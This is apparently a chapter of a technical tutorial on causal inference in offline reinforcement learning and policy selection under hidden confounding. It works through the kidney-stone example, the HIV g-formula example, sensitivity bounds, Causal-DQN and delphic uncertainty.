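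A doubly robust estimate also often varies less than one from weighting alone, because the weights multiply only the prediction errors. In a simulation by Ma and colleagues based on the kidney-stone table, both methods gave a cure rate of 83.3% for surgery, with an uncertainty of ±5.0 for weighting and ±2.6 for the doubly robust estimate. But a bad enough outcome model can make the doubly robust estimate less precise than weighting alone. With the worst model they considered, its uncertainty rose to ±5.4.

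### When a stratum contains only one action

All three methods need *overlap*, meaning that every action being compared had some chance of being chosen in every stratum. If the doctors had treated all 357 small stones by puncture, surgery's cure rate for small stones would be 0 out of 0, and the propensity in the denominator of the weighting formula would be zero.

Software may not report an error. The weighting formula adds up only the patients who had surgery, all of whom now have large stones, and returns 250.4/700, or 35.8%. If the software divides by the sum of the weights instead, it returns 73.0%, which is the cure rate for large stones alone. Both numbers look like ordinary estimates. In fact, the data show only that

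P(cure | do(surgery)) = 0.51 × p + 0.49 × 0.730

where p, surgery's unknown cure rate for small stones, could be anything from 0 to 1. The result lies between 35.8% and 86.8%, while puncture's rate is still 77.9%, so the records can't rank the two treatments.

An outcome model would fill the gap by extrapolating, but the records could not show whether its prediction was accurate. For large stones, surgery's cure rate is 4.3 percentage points higher than puncture's. A simple model might assume the same difference for small stones and predict a 90.9% cure rate for surgery, close to the true 93.1% in the original table. But if the small-stone cure rates were swapped between the treatments, as in an earlier example, the same model would predict 97.4% when the true rate was 86.7%.

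Very weak overlap is hardly better than none. If one patient with a small stone had received surgery, that patient would represent all 357, and the weighted estimate would be 86.8% if the operation worked and 35.8% if it failed. More records would help because they would eventually include more such patients, unless the hospital had a rule against operating on small stones.

A sensible response is to change the treatment only where the records include both treatments. The records still show that surgery is better for large stones. A policy that switched those patients to surgery and kept puncture for small stones would cure 80.0% of patients, compared with 77.9% for puncture alone, whatever the value of p.

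### Having the variable in training but not in use

A recorded confounder can serve two purposes. It removes bias from the comparison of actions, and if the agent also has it when acting, the policy can choose differently in each stratum. In the original table the second purpose adds nothing, because surgery is better for both stone sizes. It does matter in the variant with the small-stone cure rates swapped:

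| Policy | Original cure rates | Small-stone rates swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery for everyone | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Puncture for everyone | 77.9% | 81.2% |
| Better treatment for each stone size | 83.3% | 83.3% |

In the swapped case, an agent that is given each patient's stone size achieves a cure rate 2.1 percentage points higher than giving everyone the better single treatment. An agent that isn't given stone size when it chooses should give everyone puncture, but it still needs stone size in its training data to estimate puncture's advantage correctly. The true advantage is 1.2 points, but the pooled rates would put it at 11.1.

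Coston and colleagues use the term *runtime confounding* for cases where the confounder is in the historical data but the model can't use it as an input when making predictions. In their example, a child-abuse hotline's records include what callers said, but the software can't process the conversation in time to inform the decision about whether to investigate. In other cases a variable such as race may have influenced past decisions, but the law doesn't allow a model to use it.

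People commonly delete such a column before training, which brings the confounding back. Filling it in at run time with a guess based on the other inputs doesn't help, because the guess contains no new information. Coston and colleagues recommend training in two stages. The first fits the outcome model with all the variables. The second fits another model that predicts the first model's output from the variables available at run time. For the kidney stones, with nothing else recorded, the second stage averages the first model's predictions over all 700 patients, giving 83.3% and 77.9% for the two treatments. The doubly robust version adds the weighted correction to each prediction before the second stage. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (Barnatchez, 2026) extends the approach to prediction intervals, which give a range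 for the outcome.

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, apply the same idea to sequences of decisions. For a policy π that uses only the available variables x, each decision contributes the weight

π(a | x) / e(a | x, u)

where u stands for the variables that will be missing later. (In full, both probabilities also depend on earlier steps.) Leaving u out of the denominator as well is the mistake. In simulations with 20 available variables and three withheld ones, a method that discarded the withheld variables learned worse policies as confounding grew. Their method stayed close to a learner that had all the variables when acting.

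In their simulation of Alzheimer's treatment, correcting for the six withheld variables during training made little difference to the learned policy. Having the disease subtype available for each new patient raised the policy's value by 6.05 on average, while none of the other five variables changed it by more than 0.14. The decision to collect a variable for future cases is therefore separate from the decision to use it in training. Kim and colleagues suggest estimating the gain on data not used to learn the policies, and collecting the variable if the gain exceeds the cost.

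### Probabilities that the system logged

Sometimes weighting works even though the confounder is *not* in the data. Propensities estimated without stone size don't help, but suppose software had chosen the treatments at random, with a 24% chance of surgery for small stones and 77% for large ones, and had saved the probability of each choice. The log would contain the right weight for each patient without containing the size of the stone. The propensity cancels in every stratum, even if the analyst can't tell which patients belong to which:

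Σ_z P(z) e(a | z) × P(y | a, z) / e(a | z) = Σ_z P(z) P(y | a, z)

The right-hand side is the adjustment formula. Ma and colleagues imagined the kidney-stone data in this form and estimated surgery's cure rate at 83.3% by weighting. The estimate from a value-based learner that didn't have the stone sizes was 78.0%.

The saved probability must be the true probability of the chosen action given everything that influenced the choice, which it no longer is if staff sometimes override the software. The software must also choose with some randomness, or there is no overlap. Ma and colleagues warn that engineering problems often leave these probabilities missing or inaccurate. When a system hasn't been built yet, building in some randomness and saving the probabilities is much easier than reconstructing them later.

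### What an imitator can't reproduce

Saved probabilities can also reveal that a variable is missing. One trains a policy to imitate the logged actions from the recorded features, then measures how far its probabilities fall short of the saved ones:

gap = (1/n) Σ_i log( saved probability of a_i / imitator's probability of a_i )

A good enough imitator brings the average gap down to zero if the recorded features contain everything the behaviour policy used, but no imitator can do so if the policy also used something else. Without stone size, the best imitator of the doctors gives each treatment a 50% chance, and the gap is 0.14. Ma and colleagues report the exponential of this gap, called the *perplexity*, which is 1.15 here and would be 1 for perfect imitation.

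This solves the problem of the two imaginary hospitals with identical records. In Hospital B, where a coin flip decided every treatment, the saved probabilities would all be 50% and the gap would be zero. In Hospital A, they would vary from patient to patient for no visible reason. An imitator's raw accuracy would not distinguish the hospitals, because it would be the same in both.

A gap can also mean that the imitator is too simple. In a test on images of handwritten digits, Ma and colleagues gave two imitators all the relevant features. The more restricted one had a gap of 0.60 and the other 0.02. A more flexible imitator is therefore worth trying before concluding that a variable is missing. On the Criteo data, a more complex imitator reduced the gap only from 0.40 to 0.35. Ma and colleagues concluded that Criteo's system had used features missing from the published data, and say that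 the data set's creators confirmed this.

The hidden features are confounders only if they also affected clicks, which they probably did. The original system was estimated to get between 0.1 and 1.8 more clicks per 10,000 displays than its best imitator, which suggests that the hidden features helped it choose.

Ma and colleagues propose using the imitator to collect new data. It has no access to the hidden variable, so its actions can't depend on that variable given the recorded features, and the new log is free of this confounding. In the kidney stone example, the imitator chooses the treatment by coin toss, which amounts to a randomised trial. When Ma and colleagues reweighted the records to simulate such data, the value-based learner's estimate for surgery rose from 78.0% to the correct 83.3%. Some cases may get worse decisions while the imitator is collecting data, but one can estimate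 that loss beforehand from the old log and its saved probabilities.

### When treatment changes the confounder

So far the confounder has been fixed before a single decision. When decisions are repeated, an earlier action can also affect the confounder. For instance, a first treatment can change a patient's blood pressure, which doctors then use to choose a second. HIV treatment is a standard example. According to *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies*, before 2016 patients started antiretroviral therapy only once their count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, had fallen below a threshold. The therapy then raised the count, which in turn influenced later treatment.

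Hernán and Robins work through an invented trial in which 32,000 people may receive treatment in each of two months. In the first month, everyone has a 50% chance of treatment. In the second, the chance is 40% for people with a high CD4 count and 80% for those with a low one. Higher final scores mean better health.

| First month | CD4 count afterwards | Untreated in second month | Treated in second month | Average final score |
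|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | High | 2,400 | 1,600 | 84 |
| Untreated | Low | 2,400 | 9,600 | 52 |
| Treated | High | 4,800 | 3,200 | 76 |
| Treated | Low | 1,600 | 6,400 | 44 |

Within each row, the average score is the same with and without treatment in the second month, so the second treatment has no effect on the score. The first treatment has no effect on it either, because a coin flip decided who received it and both groups average 60. Although treatment raises CD4 counts in this example, treating people in both months should therefore give the same average score as never treating them.

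A direct comparison doesn't show this. The 9,600 people treated in both months average 54.7, while the 4,800 never treated average 68.0. Treatment seems to lower the average by 13.3 points because people with low counts, who tend to be sicker, were more likely to be treated in the second month.

Conditioning on CD4 count, the usual remedy, doesn't work either. At both levels of the count, people treated in both months score 8 points lower than those never treated. CD4 count is a collider here because it depends on both the first treatment and the patient's unrecorded underlying health. Someone whose count is low despite treatment is probably in worse health than someone whose count is low without it. In most real cases the count is also a mediator, so conditioning on it adds further bias, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains.

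So leaving CD4 count out gives the wrong answer, and so does holding it fixed. The *g-formula*, which James Robins developed in the 1980s, avoids both mistakes. For two treatments a₁ and a₂, with l the CD4 count in between, it is

E[y | do(a₁, a₂)] = Σ_l E[y | a₁, l, a₂] P(l | a₁)

The formula averages over CD4 counts like ordinary adjustment, but with a different weight. Ordinary adjustment uses P(l), how common each count is among all patients. The g-formula uses P(l | a₁), how common it is after the first treatment in question. Half the people treated in the first month had a high count afterwards, compared with a quarter of the others, so

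always treat: 0.50 × 76 + 0.50 × 44 = 60

never treat: 0.25 × 84 + 0.75 × 52 = 60

The difference is zero, as it should be. Weighting each person by the inverse of the product of their two propensities also works. Someone treated in both months gets a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.4) = 5 if their count in between was high, and 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 if it was low. The weighted average for always treating is again 60.

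Both methods need the single-decision conditions to hold at every step. Given the recorded history, nothing unrecorded may influence both the next action and later outcomes, and every action under comparison must have some chance of being chosen. The second condition, overlap, is harder to maintain in longer sequences because the weights multiply. If a policy takes five actions in a row that each had a 10% chance of being chosen in the historical data, the weight is 100,000.

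### What reinforcement learning assumes about its state

A value-based learner can do the same calculation backwards. It first estimates the final score for each combination of history and second action, then averages those estimates over the CD4 counts that follow each first action. *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* writes the g-formula for longer sequences this way, as nested averages. To evaluate a fixed policy, the learner uses the action the policy would choose at each step. To find the best policy, it uses the action with the highest value.

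The two calculations agree only if the learner's state contains enough of the history to satisfy the Markov property, which reinforcement learning usually takes for granted. In the HIV example, CD4 count looks like a perfectly good state for the second month, since it was the only thing that influenced the second treatment. Here is what happens to the comparison if the learner uses only that:

| Method | Always treat | Never treat | Difference |
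|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 54.7 | 68.0 | −13.3 |
| Ordinary adjustment for CD4 count | 56.0 | 64.0 | −8.0 |
| Value learner, state is CD4 count only | 63.7 | 56.3 | +7.5 |
| Value learner, state also includes first treatment | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0 |

With only CD4 count in its state, the learner assigns a value of 78.7 to everyone with a high count and 48.8 to everyone with a low count, whether or not they had treatment in the first month. Treatment makes high counts more common, so the learner credits it with a 7.5-point benefit that doesn't exist. A high count after treatment is a weaker sign of good health than a high count without it, but the learner can account for this only if its state also records whether the person had the earlier treatment.

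A check of the Markov property reveals this fault, unlike the confounding in the earlier two-state example. Among people with the same CD4 count and the same second treatment, the final score still depends on the first treatment, which it wouldn't if the state were complete. Even a state that contains the full recorded history isn't enough. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the behaviour policy's action probability is then mathematically the same as a propensity, but that a causal reading needs further assumptions about how the actions came about.

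Putting the whole history into the state is the safest choice in principle, but it soon leaves too few cases to compare. Two treatments and two levels of CD4 count each month produce over a million possible histories after ten months. Analysts therefore model how the confounders and the outcome depend on the past, then simulate what would happen under each policy. The R package *gfoRmula* does this for fixed treatment plans and for policies that respond to the patient's condition. If the models are wrong, the simulated results can be wrong, even when the log contains every confounder.

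## Choosing a policy when the confounder was not recorded

Without stone size, the hospitals' records contain only four counts: 273 cures and 77 failures after surgery, and 289 cures and 61 failures after puncture. The records contain no variable to adjust for, and two hospitals with opposite best treatments could have produced the same counts. But the counts rule out some possibilities, and someone still has to choose a treatment. One approach is to work out a range for each treatment's cure rate and use the ranges to choose a policy.

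### What the counts imply on their own

To know P(cure | do(surgery)), we would need to know how surgery would have turned out for all 700 patients. The records show this for the 350 who had it, of whom 78.0% recovered. Let r be the unknown cure rate that the other 350 would have had with surgery. Then

P(cure | do(surgery)) = 0.5 × 0.780 + 0.5 × r

Since r must lie between 0 and 1, surgery's cure rate lies between 39.0% and 89.0%. By the same reasoning, puncture's lies between 41.3% and 91.3%. These are called *assumption-free bounds*. Each range is 50 percentage points wide, however many records there are, because half the patients had the other treatment.

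The ranges overlap almost completely, so we can't use them to rank the treatments. Surgery could be up to 47.7 points better than puncture or up to 52.3 points worse. For any table of two treatments and two outcomes, the range for the difference is 100 points wide and includes zero, so ranking the treatments requires an assumption from outside the table.

### Limiting the hidden influence

The *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, limits how strongly the missing variable could have influenced the choice of treatment. Let e(x) be the propensity of surgery given the recorded variables x, and e(x, u) the true propensity once the missing variable u is included. The model assumes that adjusting for both x and u would be enough, and that

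1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ

Each square bracket is the odds of surgery, which is the probability of surgery divided by the probability of puncture. If Λ = 1, the missing variable had no influence on the choice, and the larger Λ is, the more influence it may have had. The four counts contain no x, and the recorded odds are 350 to 350, or 1. A Λ of 2 therefore means that no patient's chance of surgery was below one third or above two thirds.

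This also limits the inverse-propensity weights. In the records, every surgery patient has a weight of 2, but the true weight could be anywhere from 1 + 1/Λ to 1 + Λ. The highest cure rate for surgery comes from giving the cured patients large weights and the others small ones. A simple method by Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya chooses the weights freely within these limits and divides by their sum. With the kidney-stone counts, this amounts to multiplying or dividing the odds of a cure by Λ. Those odds are 273/77 = 3.55 for surgery and 289/61 = 4.74 for puncture, so the two ranges meet when

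3.55 × Λ = 4.74 / Λ, which gives Λ ≈ 1.16

Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, show that these ranges are wider than they need to be, even with unlimited data. The simple method allows weights that the records contradict. With Λ = 3.3, for example, it reaches its highest rate for surgery by letting the 350 surgery patients stand for about 1,270 people, when there were only 700. If the weights have to add up to 700, the limits that matter for the ranking become

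highest rate for surgery: 1 − (77/700) × (1 + 1/Λ)

lowest rate for puncture: 1 − (61/700) × (1 + Λ)

These are equal when Λ = 77/61, or about 1.26. The bounds are *sharp*, meaning that the values between them are exactly those compatible with the records and the chosen Λ.

| Λ | Surgery, simple | Puncture, simple | Surgery, sharp | Puncture, sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 82.6% | 78.0% | 82.6% |
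| 1.2 | 74.7–81.0% | 79.8–85.0% | 75.8–79.8% | 80.8–84.0% |
| 1.5 | 70.3–84.2% | 76.0–87.7% | 72.5–81.7% | 78.2–85.5% |
| 3.3 | 51.9–92.1% | 59.0–94.0% | 52.8–85.7% | 62.6–88.6% |
| No limit | 0–100% | 0–100% | 39.0–89.0% | 41.3–91.3% |

At Λ = 1.2, the simple ranges for the two treatments already overlap, but puncture is still ahead under the sharp ranges. At Λ = 3.3, the simple range for surgery includes a cure rate of 92.1%, which is impossible given the data, even with no assumptions.

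When the data include recorded variables x, the weights must also reproduce the population's distribution of x. This imposes infinitely many constraints, but Dorn and Guo prove that one is enough for each bound. If we calculate a particular quantile of the outcome at each value of x, the weighted average of those quantiles must equal their population average. Adding this constraint can make the range much narrower. In one of their examples, a coin toss decides the treatment, a recorded variable with standard deviation σ predicts the outcome, and Λ is 2. The sharp range for the treated average is ±0.27, while the simple range is at least √(σ² + 1) times as wide.

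All these ranges treat the table's rates as exact. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, and Dorn and Guo's method for including it is proven only for continuous outcomes, so it doesn't strictly cover a yes-or-no outcome such as a cure.

Suppose the treatment made no difference to anyone, so either treatment would have failed for the 138 patients who weren't cured. Of these, 77 had surgery and 61 had puncture, so their odds of surgery were 77/61, or 1.26, instead of 1. A hidden influence of that size on the choice of treatment is enough to produce puncture's whole lead.

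The real influence was much stronger. The odds of surgery were 263/80, or 3.3, for large stones and 87/270, or about 1/3.1, for small ones. Λ therefore has to be at least 3.3 to cover what the doctors did.

### Justifying a value of Λ

Λ can't be estimated from the records. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, point out that even the assumption that *some* finite value is large enough can't be tested. They suggest judging whether a value is large enough by comparison with the recorded variables. One leaves out each recorded variable in turn, sees how much the estimated odds of treatment change, and asks whether the unrecorded variable could plausibly have affected the odds more than, say, age. In records of hormone therapy, they found that the odds changed by a factor of between 0.8 and 1.2 for most variables, but by more for age and a few others.

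This benchmark can be too low, because a doctor may have relied on the very thing that nobody recorded. Recorded variables also vary widely in strength. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) measured how many times more likely a treatment could be for one value of a variable than for another in an intensive-care data set. The ratio was 1.2 for intoxication, 29 for a neurological diagnosis and 48 for age. (The same ratio for stone size is 3.2.) Someone who had recorded only intoxication would badly underestimate how strongly age could affect the choice of treatment.

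A *negative control*, an outcome that the treatment can't affect, can provide a lower limit on Λ. If the records show a difference in that outcome between treatments, Λ must be large enough to explain the difference.

Neither method helps with four counts, but the doctors could. If a surgeon reports operating on about three quarters of large stones, the odds of surgery for those stones are 3 to 1, so Λ must be at least 3. It is often easier to calculate the value of Λ at which the ranking is lost, then ask whether a hidden influence of that size is plausible. Here the value is 1.26, which corresponds to moving a patient's chance of surgery from 50% to 56%. That is a tiny shift for doctors who examine every patient before choosing, so puncture's lead in the pooled records is very weak evidence.

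Λ limits how strongly the missing variable can influence the choice of treatment, but not how strongly it can influence the outcome. E-values account for both. The lowest rates in the table would require the missing variable to predict almost perfectly who will recover. Stone size is a much weaker predictor, since it changes puncture's cure rate by only 18 points.

### Choosing between overlapping ranges

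Suppose the hospital accepts Λ = 3.3 and uses the sharp ranges. It still needs a rule for choosing a policy, and different rules lead to different choices.

Kallus and Zhou's rule is to improve on an existing policy in the worst case, or else to keep it. With V for the value of a policy and π₀ for the existing one (the baseline), they choose the policy π that maximises

min [V(π) − V(π₀)]

where the minimum covers every possibility that Λ allows. Keeping π₀ scores exactly zero, so the rule never picks a policy whose worst case is below that. If Λ is large enough, the result is no worse than the baseline except for sampling error, which shrinks as records accumulate. To find the minimum for a given policy, a program sorts the records by how much they favour that policy and finds the cut-off beyond which extreme weights do it most damage. It then adjusts the policy against those weights and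 repeats.

In the kidney-stone case, the natural baseline is the doctors' own practice. Unlike Kallus and Zhou's baselines, the doctors' choices did not depend only on recorded variables, but the records show directly that the doctors cured 80.3% of their patients. Switching everyone to puncture would change the treatment of only the 350 surgery patients. That switch is sure to improve on the doctors' practice only if Λ is below 1.26, so at Λ = 3.3 the rule keeps their practice.

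The result depends heavily on the baseline. A hospital that already operated on everybody would keep doing so and cure 83.3% of patients, and one that gave everybody puncture would stay at 77.9%.

Another rule ignores the baseline and picks the policy with the best worst case. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) defines both objectives and notes that they lead to the same policy when Λ = 1. At Λ = 3.3, the worst-case cure rate is 52.8% for surgery and 62.6% for puncture, so this rule gives everyone puncture, as it would at any other value of Λ. Choosing by the worst case is therefore not enough to avoid the reversal, because puncture also has the better worst case.

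A hospital can also minimise its greatest possible *regret*, the gap between the policy it chose and the best one it could have chosen. If everyone gets puncture, the regret could be up to 23 points, because surgery might cure 85.7% and puncture only 62.6%. If everyone gets surgery, it could be almost 36 points. With a lottery that sends a share q of patients to surgery, the regret could reach (1 − q) × 23 points if surgery is better and q × 36 if puncture is better. These limits are equal at q ≈ 0.39, where the regret can't exceed 14 points. The lottery also produces randomised records, which could eventually show which treatment is better. Kallus and Zhou credit the economist Charles Manski with applying this method, minimax regret, to assumption-free bounds, and call that version highly conservative. With those bounds, the method would send 48% of patients to surgery and allow a regret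 of up to 25 points.

| Rule, with Λ = 3.3 | Choice | Actual cure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Improve on the doctors in the worst case, or keep them | Keep the doctors | 80.3% |
| Maximise the worst case | Puncture for everyone | 77.9% |
| Minimise the greatest regret | Surgery for 39%, by lottery | 80.0% |

No rule chooses surgery for everyone, which would cure 83.3%, because the four counts contain no sign that surgery is better.

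Kallus and Zhou tested their rule on data from 7,233 patients in the International Stroke Trial, who were randomly assigned either aspirin alone or aspirin with a high dose of heparin. In the full data, adding heparin was harmful on average. To create confounding, they removed the 10% of heparin patients with the worst outcomes and the 10% of aspirin-only patients with the best, which made heparin look better than it was. They then learned policies from the altered records and evaluated them on untouched trial data, with aspirin alone as the baseline.

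With Λ close to 1, the robust policy did about as well as ordinary inverse-propensity weighting. As Λ grew, it improved on the baseline. Between about 1.35 and 1.65, it assigned heparin to between 1% and 20% of patients, increasingly those with a high predicted risk of death, although that prediction was not one of its inputs. Above about 2.5, it assigned aspirin alone to nearly everyone.

The pattern is sensible, but this was an easy test for a cautious method because its fallback policy was the better treatment on average. Kallus and Zhou suggest that heparin may help the patients at highest risk, a possibility an earlier review left open. At the larger values of Λ, though, the apparent benefit came from only five or six patients.

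### Worst cases in a sequence of decisions

In a sequence, the agent needs a lower limit on each action's total future reward. Li and colleagues calculate one by changing the Bellman update, the rule by which a value-based learner adds the reward to the discounted value of the next state. Let L(s, a) be the lower limit for action a in state s:

L(s, a) = P(a | s) × [r + γ × average of max L(s′, a′)] + (1 − P(a | s)) × [r_min + γ × min over s′ of max L(s′, a′)]

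P(a | s) is how often the behaviour policy took a in state s, and r is the average reward that followed. The first square bracket is the ordinary update, applied to the share of cases where the behaviour policy took a. In the remaining cases, the log has no record of what a would have done, so the update assumes the lowest possible reward, r_min, and then the worst next state, s′. The update has no Λ, so it allows confounding of any strength.

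With a single decision, this is the assumption-free lower bound. It is 0.5 × 0.780 + 0.5 × 0 = 39.0% for surgery and 41.3% for puncture. An agent that takes the action with the higher lower bound therefore chooses puncture, the same reversed ranking that the four counts give. Each bound is the share of all records in which the patient had that treatment and recovered, so the bounds rank the treatments as the return-conditioned learner does when it takes the most likely action among patients who recovered.

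Over many steps, the lower limit can fall a long way, because every mismatch could lead to the worst state. Suppose an action earns 1 per step unless the agent falls into a trap, where it earns nothing more. With γ = 0.9, never falling in is worth 10 in total. If the logs contain this action in a fraction p of cases, and it never led to the trap, its lower limit is

L = p / (1 − 0.9p)

This value is 9.1 for p = 0.99, 6.6 for p = 0.95 and only 0.9 for p = 0.5. The method can therefore guarantee much more when it learns from a consistent demonstrator than when the log contains a mixture of actions.

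The limits would be even wider if Li and colleagues did not also assume that the environment draws the hidden variable afresh at every step, so that whatever influenced the last action affects the next one only through the recorded state. Suppose patients make ten visits with a 50% chance of puncture at each, and 82.6% of punctures succeed. If the hidden variable is drawn afresh, each visit can be bounded separately, and ten punctures would succeed between 4.1 and 9.1 times. If it may carry over, the result of the tenth visit is informative only for patients who had a puncture at all ten visits, about one in a thousand, and the range for the total widens to between 0.8 and 9.8.

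The assumption that the unrecorded confounder is drawn afresh each time suits disturbances that pass quickly, such as a gust of wind that a pilot feels but the flight recorder doesn't capture. It poorly describes a patient who keeps coming back with the same stone.

### The confounding-robust deep Q-network

Li and colleagues used this update to train a neural network called Causal-DQN. Each logged step updates the value of every action. The action the demonstrator took gets the usual target, and every other action gets r_min plus the discounted value of the worst next state. The program finds that state by sampling possible next states and keeping the one with the lowest estimated value.

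Causal-DQN was tested on the twelve masked Atari games. The demonstrator saw the whole screen and was a larger network than the learners. Causal-DQN never chose an action during training and learned only from the demonstrator's actions. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Game | Demonstrator | DQN practising on the masked game | DQN learning from the demonstrator | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
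| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
| Seaquest | 1,412 | 237 | 282 | 980 |
| All twelve, relative to demonstrator | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

Causal-DQN beat the other learners in every game and the demonstrator in seven of the twelve. It often learned to play without needing the hidden part of the screen. In Gopher, where the player protects carrots from a gopher, the demonstrator tracked the gopher's movements underground. Causal-DQN couldn't see the tunnels, so it waited near the centre and moved when the gopher began to break through the surface. This worked better than the demonstrator's approach.

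The scores are impressive, but it's unclear how much of the gain came from handling confounding. Even when nothing is hidden, an ordinary deep Q-network can learn poorly from someone else's actions because it can overestimate the value of actions the demonstrator never took. Causal-DQN gives those actions the worst possible value, which keeps it close to the demonstrator, a very good player. Behaviour cloning and conservative Q-learning also stay close to the demonstrator, but neither is in the main comparison. Running both on the masked games, and Causal-DQN on the unmasked ones, would separate the effect of handling confounding from the effect of staying close to the demonstrator.

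The games also break the assumption that the hidden variable is drawn afresh at each step. In Pong, the opponent's paddle moves gradually, so its hidden position in one frame depends on its position in the last, and the mathematical guarantee doesn't strictly apply. Li and colleagues also chose to hide things that the demonstrator looked at but didn't need in order to win. A hospital can't assume that the variable missing from its records is equally unnecessary for choosing a good treatment.

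### Measuring disagreement between models

Pace and colleagues approach the problem by training several models that all fit the log but make different assumptions about what is hidden. Each model includes a hidden variable that stays fixed throughout an episode, the behaviour policy's dependence on it, and the value of each action given it. The models have different architectures and different starting assumptions about the hidden variable's distribution. If they disagree about the value of an action, the disagreement may come from confounding. Pace and colleagues call its variance *delphic uncertainty*, after the ambiguous oracle at Delphi, and subtract a multiple of it from the value targets in conservative Q-learning:

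new target = old target − λ × variance between models

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, delphic uncertainty doesn't go away with more data.

For the kidney stones, the two hospitals with identical records can serve as two such models. They value surgery at 83.3% and 78.0%, and puncture at 77.9% and 82.6%. The values differ slightly more for surgery, so surgery gets the larger penalty and puncture stays ahead. The method detects a problem here but can't correct the ranking. Its result also depends on which models the training happens to produce, and if all of them resembled Hospital B, where the doctors tossed a coin, their values would not differ.

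In a simulation of sepsis treatment that hid whether the patient had diabetes, delphic uncertainty rose with the strength of the confounding. It was highest for vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the only treatment whose effect depended on diabetes. Pace and colleagues then took records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays, hid some variables from the learners, and used those variables to evaluate the resulting policies. The table gives estimated policy values, where higher is better. Strength is the ratio of treatment probabilities described earlier.

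| Hidden from the learners | Strength | Behaviour cloning | Conservative Q-learning | With delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 variables | about 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| Nothing | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

The penalty helped when confounding was strong. At a strength of 3.2, the same as for stone size, it made no clear difference. The 95% confidence intervals are mostly about one point either way, so by these estimates the gains in the first three rows are probably real. But the evaluation could adjust only for variables in the database, and Pace and colleagues say the original records already lacked important patient information. Six clinicians who compared treatment choices without knowing which policy had made them also gave the method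 some support.

### Whether the caution costs too much

One objection to choosing a policy by its worst case is that this will hardly ever change existing practice. Pace and colleagues argue that the bounds from sensitivity analysis remain wide and are often poorly suited to long sequences of decisions. In the kidney-stone case, any Λ above 1.26 leads the method to keep the doctors' existing treatment choices, although surgery for everyone would raise the cure rate by 3 percentage points.

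Kallus and Zhou found that a robust policy can do worse than a naive one that ignores hidden confounding. In a longer version of their paper, they used the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study of hormone therapy alongside a randomised trial. The observational study had suggested that the therapy reduced heart disease by 40–50%, but the trial stopped its hormone arm early because heart disease had increased. Kallus and Zhou learned policies from the observational study and evaluated them on the trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an invented benefit from treatment, whose size they varied. When the benefit was moderate, methods that ignored hidden confounding did harm, while the robust policy did better than treating nobody for some values of Λ. When the benefit was large enough that almost everyone should have been treated, the robust policy treated too few women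 and did worse than the naive one.

This caution can therefore mean missing improvements, and more is lost when the baseline is poor. A robust policy can still change treatments where the evidence is strong enough to hold under a large Λ. If doctors used two treatments equally often, the ranking is lost when Λ reaches the ratio of the failure rates, which for the kidney stones is only about 1.26 (22.0% to 17.4%). If surgery failed 5% of the time and puncture 40% in some recorded group of patients, the ranking would hold for any Λ below 8. A robust policy could switch that group to surgery and leave everyone else's treatment unchanged.

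A sharp range can be narrowed only by adding information or another assumption, so its width isn't a fault of the method. A method that returns a single number relies on such an assumption, even if nobody stated it. Even a wide range can be useful, for example to speed up an experiment by ruling out actions whose best case is worse than another action's worst case.

An analyst can also estimate how much benefit a cautious policy loses before anyone adopts it. Kallus and Zhou train a policy for each of several values of Λ, then calculate its worst case under all the other values. In one version of the hormone data, a policy trained with Λ = 1.05 could do substantial harm if the true value was between 1.1 and 1.2. A policy trained with Λ = 1.14 was safe up to about 1.2 and lost very little benefit if the confounding was weaker.

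## Using proxies and instruments for the missing variable

The four counts covered only treatments and results, but many logs contain a little more. A *proxy* is a recorded variable that gives some information about the missing confounder, such as a blurred scan of the stone. An *instrument* is a recorded variable that influenced the choice of treatment for reasons unrelated to the patient, such as a hospital's habits. Either can narrow the range to a single number, but only under assumptions that we can't fully check from the records.

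### A scan that misreads some stones

Suppose nobody recorded the true size of the stones, but every patient had a scan that classed the stone as small or large and was sometimes wrong. The obvious approach is to adjust for the scan reading as if it were the true size. The table shows what this gives for the kidney-stone counts if the scan misreads both sizes equally often and its errors are unrelated to the treatment or the outcome.

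| Wrong readings | Surgery | Puncture | Surgery's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 77.9% | +5.4 points |
| 10% | 81.0% | 80.0% | +1.0 |
| 20% | 79.6% | 81.2% | −1.7 |
| 50% | 78.0% | 82.6% | −4.6 |

When 10% of the scan readings are wrong, surgery is still ahead, but by much less than its true lead. The ranking flips at about 13%. At 50%, the scan contains no information, so adjusting for it gives the pooled rates.

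The adjustment fails because patients with the same reading can have stones of different sizes. When the scan misclassifies 20% of stones, 43% of the surgery patients with a "small" reading have large stones, compared with 7% of the puncture patients. Puncture then has the higher cure rate within each reading (85.4% against 84.5% for "small", 76.9% against 74.5% for "large"). An analyst would therefore find that puncture did better in the pooled records and in both groups, and would have no sign that the adjustment had failed.

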